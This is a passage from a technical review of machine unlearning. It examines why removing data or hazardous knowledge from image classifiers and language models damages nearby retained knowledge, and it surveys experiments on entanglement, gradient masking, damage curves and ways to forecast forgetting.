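where m is the number of forgotten examples. With 5,000 examples, the chance of a difference of two percentage points or more is below 4 per cent. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, retrained a network without 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. It classified 86.3 per cent of the deleted images correctly, and 85.9 per cent of the test images. A method that drives accuracy on such a forget set towards zero therefore moves away from the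 retrained reference.

Gradient ascent can move a model away from the retrained one even when combined with training on retained data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analysed logistic regression in which groups of examples use separate weights. Suppose one group contains 300 of 900 retained examples and 20 of 100 forgotten ones, all of which push its weight upwards. With weight decay of 0.1, their formulas give a weight of 1.08 for the original model and 1.10 for the retrained one. Removal should raise the weight slightly because the group makes up a larger share of the retained data than of the full data. The combined method instead lowers it to 0.68, so every step towards its solution increases the distance from the retrained model.

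### Near-duplicates

Target mismatch is greatest when the retain set contains a near-duplicate of a forgotten example. Suppose the correct output for both is 1 and their inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A linear model retrained on the near-duplicate alone still outputs 0.99 for the forgotten example, so correctly removing that example lowers its output by only 0.01. If a method pushes the forgotten example's output to zero by training on that example alone, the near-duplicate's output falls from 1 to about 0.01.

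Image networks can also classify deleted images correctly after being retrained without them. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a network retrained without a random forget set misclassified 5.6 per cent of the deleted images. The paper also searched for the forget set that was hardest to unlearn, and the network retrained without that set classified every deleted image correctly. The retained data evidently contained enough information to classify them.

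This makes a request such as "remove this picture" ambiguous. Removing the influence of one copy should leave the model's answer unchanged, because the retained copy supports it. To remove the knowledge itself, the developer has to add the other copies to the forget set and decide how different an example must be to count as separate. *Data Duplication* (2025) shows that an attacker who plants copies in the training data and then requests the removal of only some can make unlearning appear to fail, even when the developer retrains from scratch. In its experiments, near-duplicates also got past a deduplication step.

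The forget set and the trained model may not contain enough information to determine what retraining without the deleted data would produce. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) uses a simple learner that stores only the lowest number with a positive label. For example, it learns the threshold 2 from the positive numbers 2, 2.1 and 9, and also from 2, 8 and 9. Retraining without 2 gives a threshold of 2.1 in the first case and 8 in the second. A method given only the original threshold and the deleted number cannot determine which new threshold is correct. Similarly, gradient ascent on the forget set alone uses no information about whether a near-duplicate remains in the training data.

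### When an intermediate peak could return

The hump can reappear if a method uses the retrained model's answers as its targets but trains only on the forget set. In the two-example linear model, the retrained output for the forgotten example differs from the original by at most √(1 − c²). Learning the forgotten example after its neighbour would require the same correction. The worst-case damage to the neighbour is again c²(1 − c²), which peaks at a cosine of 0.71.

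It can also reappear in methods that train on both sets. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analysed linear regression with an objective that subtracts ρ times the forget loss from the retain loss. For one forgotten example, the difference in output from the retrained model is exactly

(ρ/n) × k × e / (1 − (ρ/n)h),

where n is the size of the original dataset and e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The cross-leverage k measures the overlap between the forgotten example and the one we are testing, after allowing for how strongly the retained data constrain each direction. The self-leverage h is the same measure for the forgotten example with itself, and the formula requires (ρ/n)h to be below 1.

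If the retrained model already answers the forgotten example correctly, its error e is zero and this method agrees with retraining at every similarity. Close neighbours can make e small while making k large, so the product of e and k may peak at an intermediate similarity. In the two-weight example with worst-case labels, ρ of 0.2 and weight decay of 0.5, the retained neighbour's output differs from retraining by 0.045 at a cosine of 0.9, 0.052 at 0.5 and 0.012 at 0.1. If e were 1 at every similarity, the differences would be 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01, with no intermediate peak.

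Protecting only the closest neighbours could also produce a peak in damage. Suppose a method keeps the outputs fixed for all examples whose cosine with the forgotten example is above 0.8, and the remaining neighbours share nothing with the protected ones beyond what both share with the forgotten example. The damage to the unprotected neighbours is still c², so it is greatest just below 0.8.

The damage can be larger when protected and unprotected neighbours share other features. For example, suppose the forgotten input is (1, 0), the protected neighbour is (0.9, 0.44) and the unprotected one is (0.5, 0.87). To move the forgotten output by one unit without changing the protected one, the update has to be about (1, −2.1). The squared error on the unprotected neighbour is then about 1.7, compared with 0.25 without protection. The error could be even larger on an input perpendicular to the forgotten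 one, so protection may move the damage to inputs far from the forgotten one instead of creating a peak at intermediate similarity.

The image experiments do not show such a peak. On CIFAR-100, Dolgova and Stich found the largest deviations from retraining among the images most similar to the forget set. For each forgotten image, Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues measured damage on the nearest retained image of the same class, which cannot reveal a peak further away. Damage curves from language models are separate evidence, but they are not a direct test. A direct test would need to protect neighbours only up to a chosen similarity and then measure the damage on both sides of that boundary.

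## Experiments that vary the overlap

In image classifiers, unlearning tends to do the most harm on images close to the forget set. This pattern does not prove that overlap causes the harm, because those images may also share the forget set's labels or be harder to classify. Researchers can test this better by varying the overlap and checking whether the harm changes too. They can choose different forget sets for one trained model, or train several models that represent the same data differently.

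### Different forget sets for one model

Zhao and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2024. They took a trained network's activations just before its last layer as each image's position. Their entanglement score compares the spread of the retain and forget sets with the distance between their centres:

ES = (V_R + V_S) / [½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²)].

Here μ_R and μ_S are the average positions of the retain set and the forget set, and μ is the average position of all training images. V_R and V_S are the average squared distances of each set's images from μ_R and μ_S respectively. If V_R and V_S are both 1, and μ_R and μ_S are each 1 away from μ, the score is 2. If those distances from μ shrink to 0.1, the score rises to 200.

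The formula gives no direct way to pick a forget set with a particular score, so Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by their distance from μ. The 3,000 images furthest from μ formed the low-entanglement forget set, and blocks of 3,000 images nearer to it formed the medium and high ones. On CIFAR-10 the average scores were 310 (low), 1,077 (medium) and 1,612 (high). We calculate that a random 3,000 of the 45,000 training images would score about 13,000, so even the "high" set is less entangled than a random one by this measure.

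The score also ignores the shape of the two sets. If the forget set formed a ring around the retain set, the two would have the same centre and a very high score, even though they would not mix. As a check, Zhao and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can also detect differences in shape. MMD ranked the forget sets in the same order, but its values on CIFAR-100 differed by less than 0.1 per cent.

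They judged each unlearning method by a tug-of-war score:

ToW = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test).

Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference, on the forget set, the retain set or the test images. A score of 1 means the accuracies match on all three.

The table shows the scores for CIFAR-10. SCRUB trains a model to match the original model on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. SalUn is a form of random relabelling that changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

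| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Random labels | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

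Every method did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement one, and the two relabelling methods did worst. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when relabelling trains the model to give a confident wrong answer for a forgotten image, it also shifts the model towards that answer for nearby retained images.

Their accuracy figures support this only in part. SalUn's retain accuracy rose from 91 per cent on the low-entanglement set to almost 100 per cent on the high-entanglement one. Its poor score there came from the forget set, where its accuracy was 41 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the retrained model. With random labels, retain accuracy fell from 95 to 92 per cent, but the largest error was again on the forget set (32 per cent instead of 77). The target mismatch that Dolgova and Stich describe explains these figures better. There may still be damage to neighbours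 that an average over 42,000 retained images hides.

Relabelling was not always the worst choice. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the relabelling method SalUn scored 0.58 on the high-entanglement set with one type of network, compared with 0.48 for gradient ascent and 0.44 for influence unlearning.

### More to remove as well as more overlap

In these experiments, forget sets that overlapped more with the retain set also required a larger correction to the model. With no unlearning, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.76 as the overlap grew (first row of the CIFAR-10 table), and on Tiny-ImageNet it fell from 0.92 to 0.38. The score fell because the retrained model, which is the target, classified fewer of the forgotten images correctly, so the original model was further from it. None of this drop was collateral damage, since the original model was unchanged.

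Part of the reason is memorization, which Zhao and colleagues measure as how much training on an image changes the chance of classifying it correctly. Average memorization rose from 0.08 in the low-entanglement set to 0.39 in the high-entanglement set. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, they chose forget sets by memorization alone. Gradient ascent's score fell from 0.94 on the least memorized images to 0.33 on the most memorized, while SalUn's rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The retrained model classified only 23 per cent of the most memorized images correctly, so SalUn, which causes many wrong answers, came closer to matching it.

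Zhao and colleagues argue that memorization and entanglement are distinct. In their memorization experiment, the most memorized forget set had the lowest entanglement score, so sorting by memorization does not sort by entanglement. However, the forget sets chosen to vary in entanglement still differed in memorization.

Accuracy on the retain set measures damage more directly than the combined score. For gradient ascent on Tiny-ImageNet, it fell from 99 to 91 to 80 per cent as entanglement rose. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 99.9 to 96.5 per cent, then rose to 97.9 per cent. The Tiny-ImageNet result is what we would expect if overlap causes damage, but the larger corrections could also have produced it.

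Evidence from language models has similar weaknesses. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact was connected to other facts in a model. The model recalled well-connected facts more often than poorly connected ones before unlearning, but less often after gradient ascent with a penalty on other changes. The average correlations after gradient ascent were between −0.14 and −0.25, and a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. The relationship stayed positive with another unlearning method. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead added a term to the algorithm that pushes the forget set's features away from the retained ones. This lowered entanglement, but any benefit could come from another effect of the term.

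### Controlling where a network learns

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt varied only the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same. To produce models with different amounts of overlap, they adapted gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data.

Training normally works out each weight's gradient by passing error signals backwards through the network. The signal at a point v is a sum over the points u that receive its output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each term in that sum by a mask α:

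signal at v = Σ α × (signal at u) × (rate at which u changes with v).

The mask can differ for each training example. A mask of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 on a connection blocks the gradient along it. The masks apply only to the backward pass, so they don't change the network's outputs at that step.

Routing a few examples can also affect related ones. When Cloud and colleagues trained a language model, they routed only the word "California" to one number in the network's activations. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also linked to that number. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They propose that routing creates useful features in the chosen region, which the network then uses on related text. This shrinks the residual, the error that remains on that text, so there is less error to drive learning of the same features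 elsewhere.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a variant of gradient routing. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then sets some of them to zero before updating the weights. The original form of routing blocks error signals on their way through the network, which also changes the gradients of other weights and so disrupts training more. It also lets some unwanted updates through.

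SGTM first reserves a small part of every layer for the target topic, in this case biology. The reserved part is one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word's representation. Training then treats each text in one of the following ways:

| Text | While the model predicts the text | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
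| Biology | The whole network is active | Only the biology weights |
| A random 10% of other text | The biology weights are set to zero | Only the other weights |
| The remaining 90% of other text | The whole network is active | All weights |

The method in the second row trains the model to handle other topics without its biology weights. Shilov and colleagues delete those weights after training, but Wybitul and colleagues keep them because they want a model that still contains the biology knowledge and differs only in how separately it stores that knowledge.

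### Six language models trained on the same text

Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on about 3.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, the forget set, made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the adjacent topics, and everything else was the retain set. The models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their training steps, and ordinary training before that. If the SGTM steps had been spread evenly through training, absorption would have made even the 20 per cent model quite separated.

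To check that this worked, they averaged each text's final-layer activations and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. They then compared biology with the other topics using the entanglement score, MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of vectors onto many random directions and measures how far the projected points of one set would have to move to match the other.

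Biology moved further from the retained topics on every measure as the share of masked steps rose. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the models fell into two groups, with biology less separated at 0 to 40 per cent and more separated at 60 to 100 per cent. The adjacent topics also moved away from the retained ones, but only a quarter to a third as far. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this happened because medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled biology.

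They then removed biology from every model using three methods, without telling the methods how the models had been trained:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the error on biology, particularly for words that the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. It does not use the biology text at all.
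- RMU redirects the model's internal activations for biology text.

For each method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds and kept the best trade-offs between forgetting and damage. They then compared models whose loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

| Method | How much less retain loss rose in the most separated models than in the one without masking | Result on adjacent topics |
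|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times less damage |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping error bars | Same order, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

WGA gave the clearest result, and the models fell into the same two groups as in the separation measures. With WDR, the averages followed the expected order, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. With RMU, the 20 per cent model did about as well as the most separated ones, although the separation measures put it in the other group. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, changing retain loss about a hundred times less than WDR did. This may be why no order was visible on the adjacent topics.

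The weak WDR result makes sense if damage depends on overlap multiplied by the correction. WDR does not specify any particular change in the model's answers about biology, so there is no direct correction for the overlap to spread. Wybitul and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Other effects of masking

This is better evidence that overlap causes damage than the image experiments provide, because the forget set is the same for every model. But masking changes the training process, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it may change other properties of the models.

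One of these is how well the models know biology before unlearning. In the same set-up, with masking throughout training, Shilov and colleagues found that the model had learned biology poorly before they deleted anything. An ordinary model could reach the same loss on biology with 85 per cent less computation. Wybitul and colleagues allow for different starting points by measuring the rise in loss from each model's own level, but equal rises can require corrections of different sizes. Suppose a model chooses between two words. If it starts with a probability of 90 per cent on the right word, raising its loss by 0.4 means lowering that word's logit by about 1.8. If it starts at 50 per cent, lowering the logit by about 0.7 is enough. Some of the separated models' advantage could therefore come from needing smaller corrections.

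Masking also stores biology in a small set of weights and trains the model to work without them. This is part of the intended change if overlap is defined broadly enough to include shared parameters. But the separation measures use only final-layer activations, so they can't show whether the benefit comes from separate representations, separate weights or practice at working without the biology weights. A useful control would be to mask a different topic, such as sport, for the same share of training and then remove biology. If damage fell just as much, separation from biology would not be the reason.

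The experiment also used only one trained model at each level of masking. The five seeds repeat only the unlearning, so the error bars leave out variation between models trained in the same way. That variation might explain the exception at 20 per cent. The models are small, and Wybitul and colleagues removed only one topic, biology. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported for these models, but the fourfold figure may not carry over to others.

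### Training a model for later removal

If separation reduces damage, developers could train models to keep hazardous knowledge separate from the start. This was the original purpose of SGTM. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of training. A weak filter removed only articles on biology, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

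The drop in performance is expressed as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5 per cent means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5 per cent less compute.

| Topic | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher is better) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology, but it also substantially hurt performance on the adjacent topics. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since knowing biology helps a model predict medical text. The filters have negative penalties on general topics because Shilov and colleagues kept the amount of training constant, so the filtered models trained on more general text.

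SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish, and deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. With 20 per cent of it unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first leakage, and here it was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns normally from any text the filter misses.

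Absorption explains this tolerance. When Shilov and colleagues switched off the masks and measured the gradients, Spanish text still mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. The removal was also hard to reverse. Returning the SGTM model's biology loss to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million biology tokens of training, the same as for the strict filter, compared with only 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU.

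Separation worsens performance on biology even before the knowledge is deleted. A looser version of SGTM, which let biology text update some shared weights, reduced the compute penalty on biology before deletion from 85 to 30 per cent. After deletion the penalty was 88 per cent, so the looser version also removed less. In earlier work by Cloud and colleagues, performance on retained text fell in proportion to the amount of data they routed, and the results were sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask.

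Developers also have to choose the target before training. This may be practical for a known hazard such as weapons-related biology, but not for personal data that someone asks a company to delete after the model is trained. Because of absorption, the labels don't have to cover all of the target, but developers still have to define the topic and reserve part of the network for it.

A later method gives each of several hazardous topics its own module, which a developer can switch on or off for different users. In Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a single model with these modules came close to matching several models that had each trained without one of the topics. The tests covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its Claude models. It warns that some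 hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any training method to separate them cleanly.

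## Measuring and forecasting which knowledge will be damaged

Most developers have to remove knowledge from an existing model, so they cannot choose how separately it stores that knowledge. They can measure the damage after a removal and try to forecast it beforehand.

### Averages that hide local damage

Developers often check for collateral damage using the average score on a general test such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Suppose 1 per cent of a test's questions concern neighbours of the forget set, and accuracy on those questions falls by 40 percentage points. The average falls by only 0.4 points, which a developer could mistake for noise.

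TOFU gave an early sign of local damage in 2024. Besides the forget set, Maini and colleagues tested their models on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. Performance tended to fall on all three, particularly on the remaining fictitious authors, who most resemble the forgotten ones. Maini and colleagues called this knowledge entanglement and compared it to catastrophic forgetting.

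Later benchmarks show that a general score can miss damage to knowledge close to the forget set. *RA²* (2026) describes an unlearning method that uses anchors to protect retained knowledge. Cutting the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered accuracy on questions adjacent to the forget set from 41.8 to 37.0 per cent, but MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

The choice of retained questions matters too. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), models seemed to forget and retain well when retention was checked on the same examples they had trained on during unlearning. They turned out to have forgotten too much when tested on a broader set of questions, which ranged from the target itself to distant topics and included some that shared only the target's sentence structure or vocabulary.

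### Damage curves over semantic distance

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replace the single average with a curve. For each distance x from the target, they calculate

damage(x) = average of [U(original model, c) − U(unlearned model, c)],

where the average covers every topic c at that distance. U can be any measure of performance. Here it is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. If the original model gets 70 per cent right at some distance and the unlearned model 55 per cent, the damage there is 15 points.

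They built the questions from the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, in three steps:

1. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 names the main topic of each of the 1,273 WMDP questions. A question about how anthrax produces its toxin, for example, gets the topic *Bacillus anthracis*. This gives 584 different topics.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a text-encoding network produces so that similar texts get similar lists. An article's rank in the search results is its distance from the topic.
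3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five questions about them, each with four possible answers.

The result is 352,961 different questions, with roughly 2,600 to 2,750 at each distance. The search results for *Influenza B virus* show what the distances mean:

| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
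| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | Lists of films, Berkeley DB (a database program) |

Rank is a rough measure of relevance. Wikipedia has so many articles related to influenza that the 400th closest may still be relevant, while for a subject with less coverage the 50th may not be. Words with several meanings also cause errors. For example, the article closest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name.

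Rinberg and colleagues checked the ranking by showing online workers a topic and two articles and asking which article was more closely related to the topic. The workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time when one article was very close to the topic and the other was distant, but did no better than chance when both were distant. The curve can therefore support comparisons between broad bands of distance, but not between distant ranks such as 600 and 700.

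### Eight methods and four base models

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. All eight reduced accuracy well beyond the target, with smaller losses at greater distances. The pattern varied by method:

| Method | How it works | Pattern of damage |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set | Among the largest losses, both near and far |
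| TAR | Prepares the model to resist later training that would restore the knowledge | Among the largest losses, both near and far |
| RR | Sends activations for the forget set in unrelated directions | Accuracy close to the original far from the target |
| PB&J | Removes activation directions linked to the target | Accuracy close to the original far from the target |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that does not know the topic | Sharp early loss, then partial recovery as unlearning continues |
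| RMU | Pushes activations for the forget set towards a random vector | Steadily growing loss as unlearning continues |

The other two methods were RepNoise, which makes activations for the forget set resemble random noise, and a version of RMU with adversarial training.

These differences do not show which method is most precise. Methods that removed more near the target also tended to do more damage far from it, so a method with little distant damage may have removed less overall. A fair comparison would hold the amount of forgetting constant, as Wybitul and colleagues did when they compared models at the same rise in biology loss. The results for ELM and RMU also show that the damage depends on when the developer stops the unlearning process.

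In a 2026 revision, Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the test on three more base models, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. Each method's curves were nearly identical in shape and size across models. A developer might therefore be able to estimate a method's typical damage curve on one model and apply it to another. The evidence is stronger for ELM, which they ran on all four base models, than for RMU, which they ran on two. They did not repeat the test for the other six methods.

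Most methods left accuracy much lower on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the closest Wikipedia article. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings without removing the underlying concepts. The gap would be a failure of removal if the closest article is *Anthrax weaponization*, but a success if it is about an ordinary medical topic, so they don't specify an ideal damage curve.

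Part of the gap may arise because the WMDP questions and the Wikipedia questions have different origins and so differ in difficulty. The human study found that the generated questions were about equally hard at every distance, but it did not compare them with the WMDP questions. The gap is also smaller when the curve uses embedding similarity instead of rank, because ranking exaggerates small differences between close articles.

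The curve may overstate damage at large distances. Unlearning targets all the WMDP topics together, but RippleBench measures distance from one topic at a time. An article that ranks 900th for anthrax may rank third for influenza, and its questions count at both distances. On average, each question appears at almost eight distances. Some of the apparent damage far from one target may therefore be damage close to another. Rinberg and colleagues mention the alternative of using only each article's smallest distance, which would avoid this problem.

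### Gradient similarity

A damage curve describes damage that has already happened, so a developer who wants to forecast damage needs a measure that is available before the removal. The one-step formula for the change in loss suggests comparing gradients.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this idea for knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a model. If an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, for example, the model should also change its answer about his language to Arabic. Their measure, GradSim, compares the edited fact x with a related fact y:

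GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y)).

P is the probability that the model gives the stated answer, and ∇P is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights. Suppose a model has two weights and the target fact's gradient is (3, 4). To remove the fact, we move the weights by −0.01 × (3, 4), which lowers the probability of its answer by about 0.25. GradSim and the predicted effects on three other facts are:

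| Gradient of the other fact | Inner product with (3, 4) | GradSim | Predicted fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| (0, 5) | 20 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of the first fact should fall almost as much as the target's, the second four-fifths as much, and the third not at all. An edit in the opposite direction would raise the first two probabilities.

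GradSim matches the predicted changes because all four gradients have a length of 5. A fact with the gradient (0.4, 0.3) also has a GradSim of 0.96, but its probability would fall by only 0.024. The prediction leaves out curvature, so a larger step could still harm the third fact.

However, because the cosine ignores gradient length, it can still detect overlap with a well-learned fact, whose loss gradient is close to zero.

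Qin and colleagues compared GradSim with the results of two editing methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. For facts that should change after an edit, the correlation between GradSim and success reached 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Some of the correlation may come from the difference between these clusters.

GradSim did not correlate significantly with the change in probability for facts that should stay the same after an edit. Changes to these facts are the closest equivalent to collateral damage in unlearning. The strong correlation therefore supports using GradSim to forecast wanted changes in knowledge editing. Its value for forecasting unwanted changes in unlearning remains untested.

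### Form and meaning

In the same experiments, gradient similarity did not always follow meaning. After an edit made DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also tended to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The fact and its negation had very similar gradients. But the same fact in English and Chinese had a GradSim near zero in a bilingual model, and edits in one language often did not carry over to the other.

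Unlearning can damage knowledge tested by questions that are similar in form to the forgotten ones. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, removed knowledge about particular entities and compared the damage to different groups of retained questions. Questions with a similar sentence structure to the forget set were damaged most. Chang and Lee conclude that syntax may matter more than a shared subject or a link between entities.

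Suppose a developer wants a model to forget where one author was born. A test set chosen only by subject would cover questions about that author's books, but it could miss damage to questions about other authors' birthplaces, which are similar in form. This damage may occur because the model uses the same features to produce the same kind of answer, so suppressing that answer for one author affects the others.

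*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a related effect in the recovery of removed knowledge. Using TOFU, it compares two kinds of harmless further training after a model has forgotten some authors' names, one on other questions about the same authors and one on questions about different authors' names. The second kind is about twice as similar in syntax to the forgotten questions (0.45 compared with 0.23, by the paper's measure), and the paper identifies syntax as an overlooked driver of relearning. Because this result concerns recovery, it is only indirect evidence about collateral damage.

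Whether two facts appeared together in the training data also helps predict whether removing one will damage the other. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models on the same facts about fictitious people but arranged the text differently. Removing one fact while keeping the others was much harder when the facts shared a passage than when each had its own sentence. Removing a whole passage was easier than removing single facts from it. A developer with access to the training data could use this to identify facts at risk even when they differ from the target in both subject and form.

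Wu and colleagues also found that removal was harder when the training data stated the forget facts in three different ways, and easier when it stated the retained facts in three different ways. Removal may therefore do different amounts of damage to two pairs of facts that are equally similar in meaning.

### Hidden-state similarity

Comparing hidden states, a model's internal activations for a text, takes less computation than comparing gradients, but it gives the right kernel only in some cases. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tested trained and untrained forecasts of forgetting when language models learned to correct individual mistakes.

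In one example, FLAN-T5 had correctly classified two questions about losing weight quickly as duplicates. Training it to answer a question about research methods, which has no obvious connection to weight loss, caused it to classify them as different.

Before training, the logits on the old example were −2.23 for "duplicates" and −2.30 for "not". Training lowered these two logits by 3.78 and 3.38 on the research question, and by 0.40 and 0.26 on the old example. About a tenth of the change carried over, which was enough to reverse the 0.07 lead and change the answer. Whether an answer changes therefore also depends on how close the alternatives were.

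For a small update, the kernel predicts the change on an old example:

change on old example = Θ(old, new) × Θ(new, new)⁻¹ × change on new example.

In the animal network, the kernel value is 1 between the sparrow and the penguin and 2 between the penguin and itself, so the sparrow's output moves half as far as the penguin's.

If only a language model's last layer is trainable, the kernel depends on hidden states that can be computed once and stored. If other layers also change, an exact kernel requires gradients for every possible output token, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Jin and Ren compared four forecasts that need less. The first picks out examples that earlier corrections often caused the model to forget. The second uses the original hidden states as though only the last layer would change. The third uses a simplified kernel trained to predict how far each logit will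 move. The fourth uses a separate encoder trained to recognise pairs in which learning one example causes the model to forget the other.

They scored each forecast by F1, which combines the share of predicted examples that the model forgot with the share of forgotten examples that the forecast included. A perfect score is 100.

| Forecast | BART0, last layer | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5, last layer | FLAN-T5, all weights |
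|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of forgetting | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| Original hidden states | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Trained kernel | 73.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 40.9 |
| Trained encoder | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

Similarity between hidden states before training forecast forgetting fairly well when only the last layer changed, as the frozen-feature theory predicts. It did much worse when all the weights changed, so it is not a reliable forecast for ordinary fine-tuning. Training the kernel raised the scores for that case, but on FLAN-T5 the trained kernel still did worse than a forecast based on how often each example had been forgotten before.

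Past frequency was a strong baseline, although it ignores what the model is about to learn. On FLAN-T5 with all weights trainable, the trained encoder scored only 3 points higher. Some examples are therefore easily forgotten under many different updates, perhaps because the model already scores another answer nearly as high. The encoder's advantage was also small when Jin and Ren tested it with BART0 on corrections from new tasks, where it scored 50.1 against 46.2 for past frequency.

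The forecasts still had practical value. When BART0 learned a series of corrections, replaying randomly chosen old examples left a 5.8 per cent drop in accuracy on the old tasks. Replaying the examples that the encoder predicted would be forgotten reduced the drop to 1.6 per cent, and replaying those the model had actually forgotten reduced it to 0.9 per cent. However, these experiments used fine-tuning on correct answers. A forecast for unlearning would need records of which examples a model forgets when it is trained to suppress an answer.

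### Forecasting unlearning damage from text

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, forecast damage from unlearning itself. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. For each of the 100 forget sets, they ran three unlearning methods on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), and UNDIAL. NPO lowers the probability of the forget text in a more restrained way than gradient ascent. UNDIAL trains a model to match a version of its own outputs in which the logits of the words to forget are reduced.

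They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which doubles when the typical probability of the correct next token halves. Average damage always fell from the forget set to other passages in the same subject area, and again to passages in other areas. They also checked one case, gradient ascent on Llama, with multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
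|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject area | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subject areas | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

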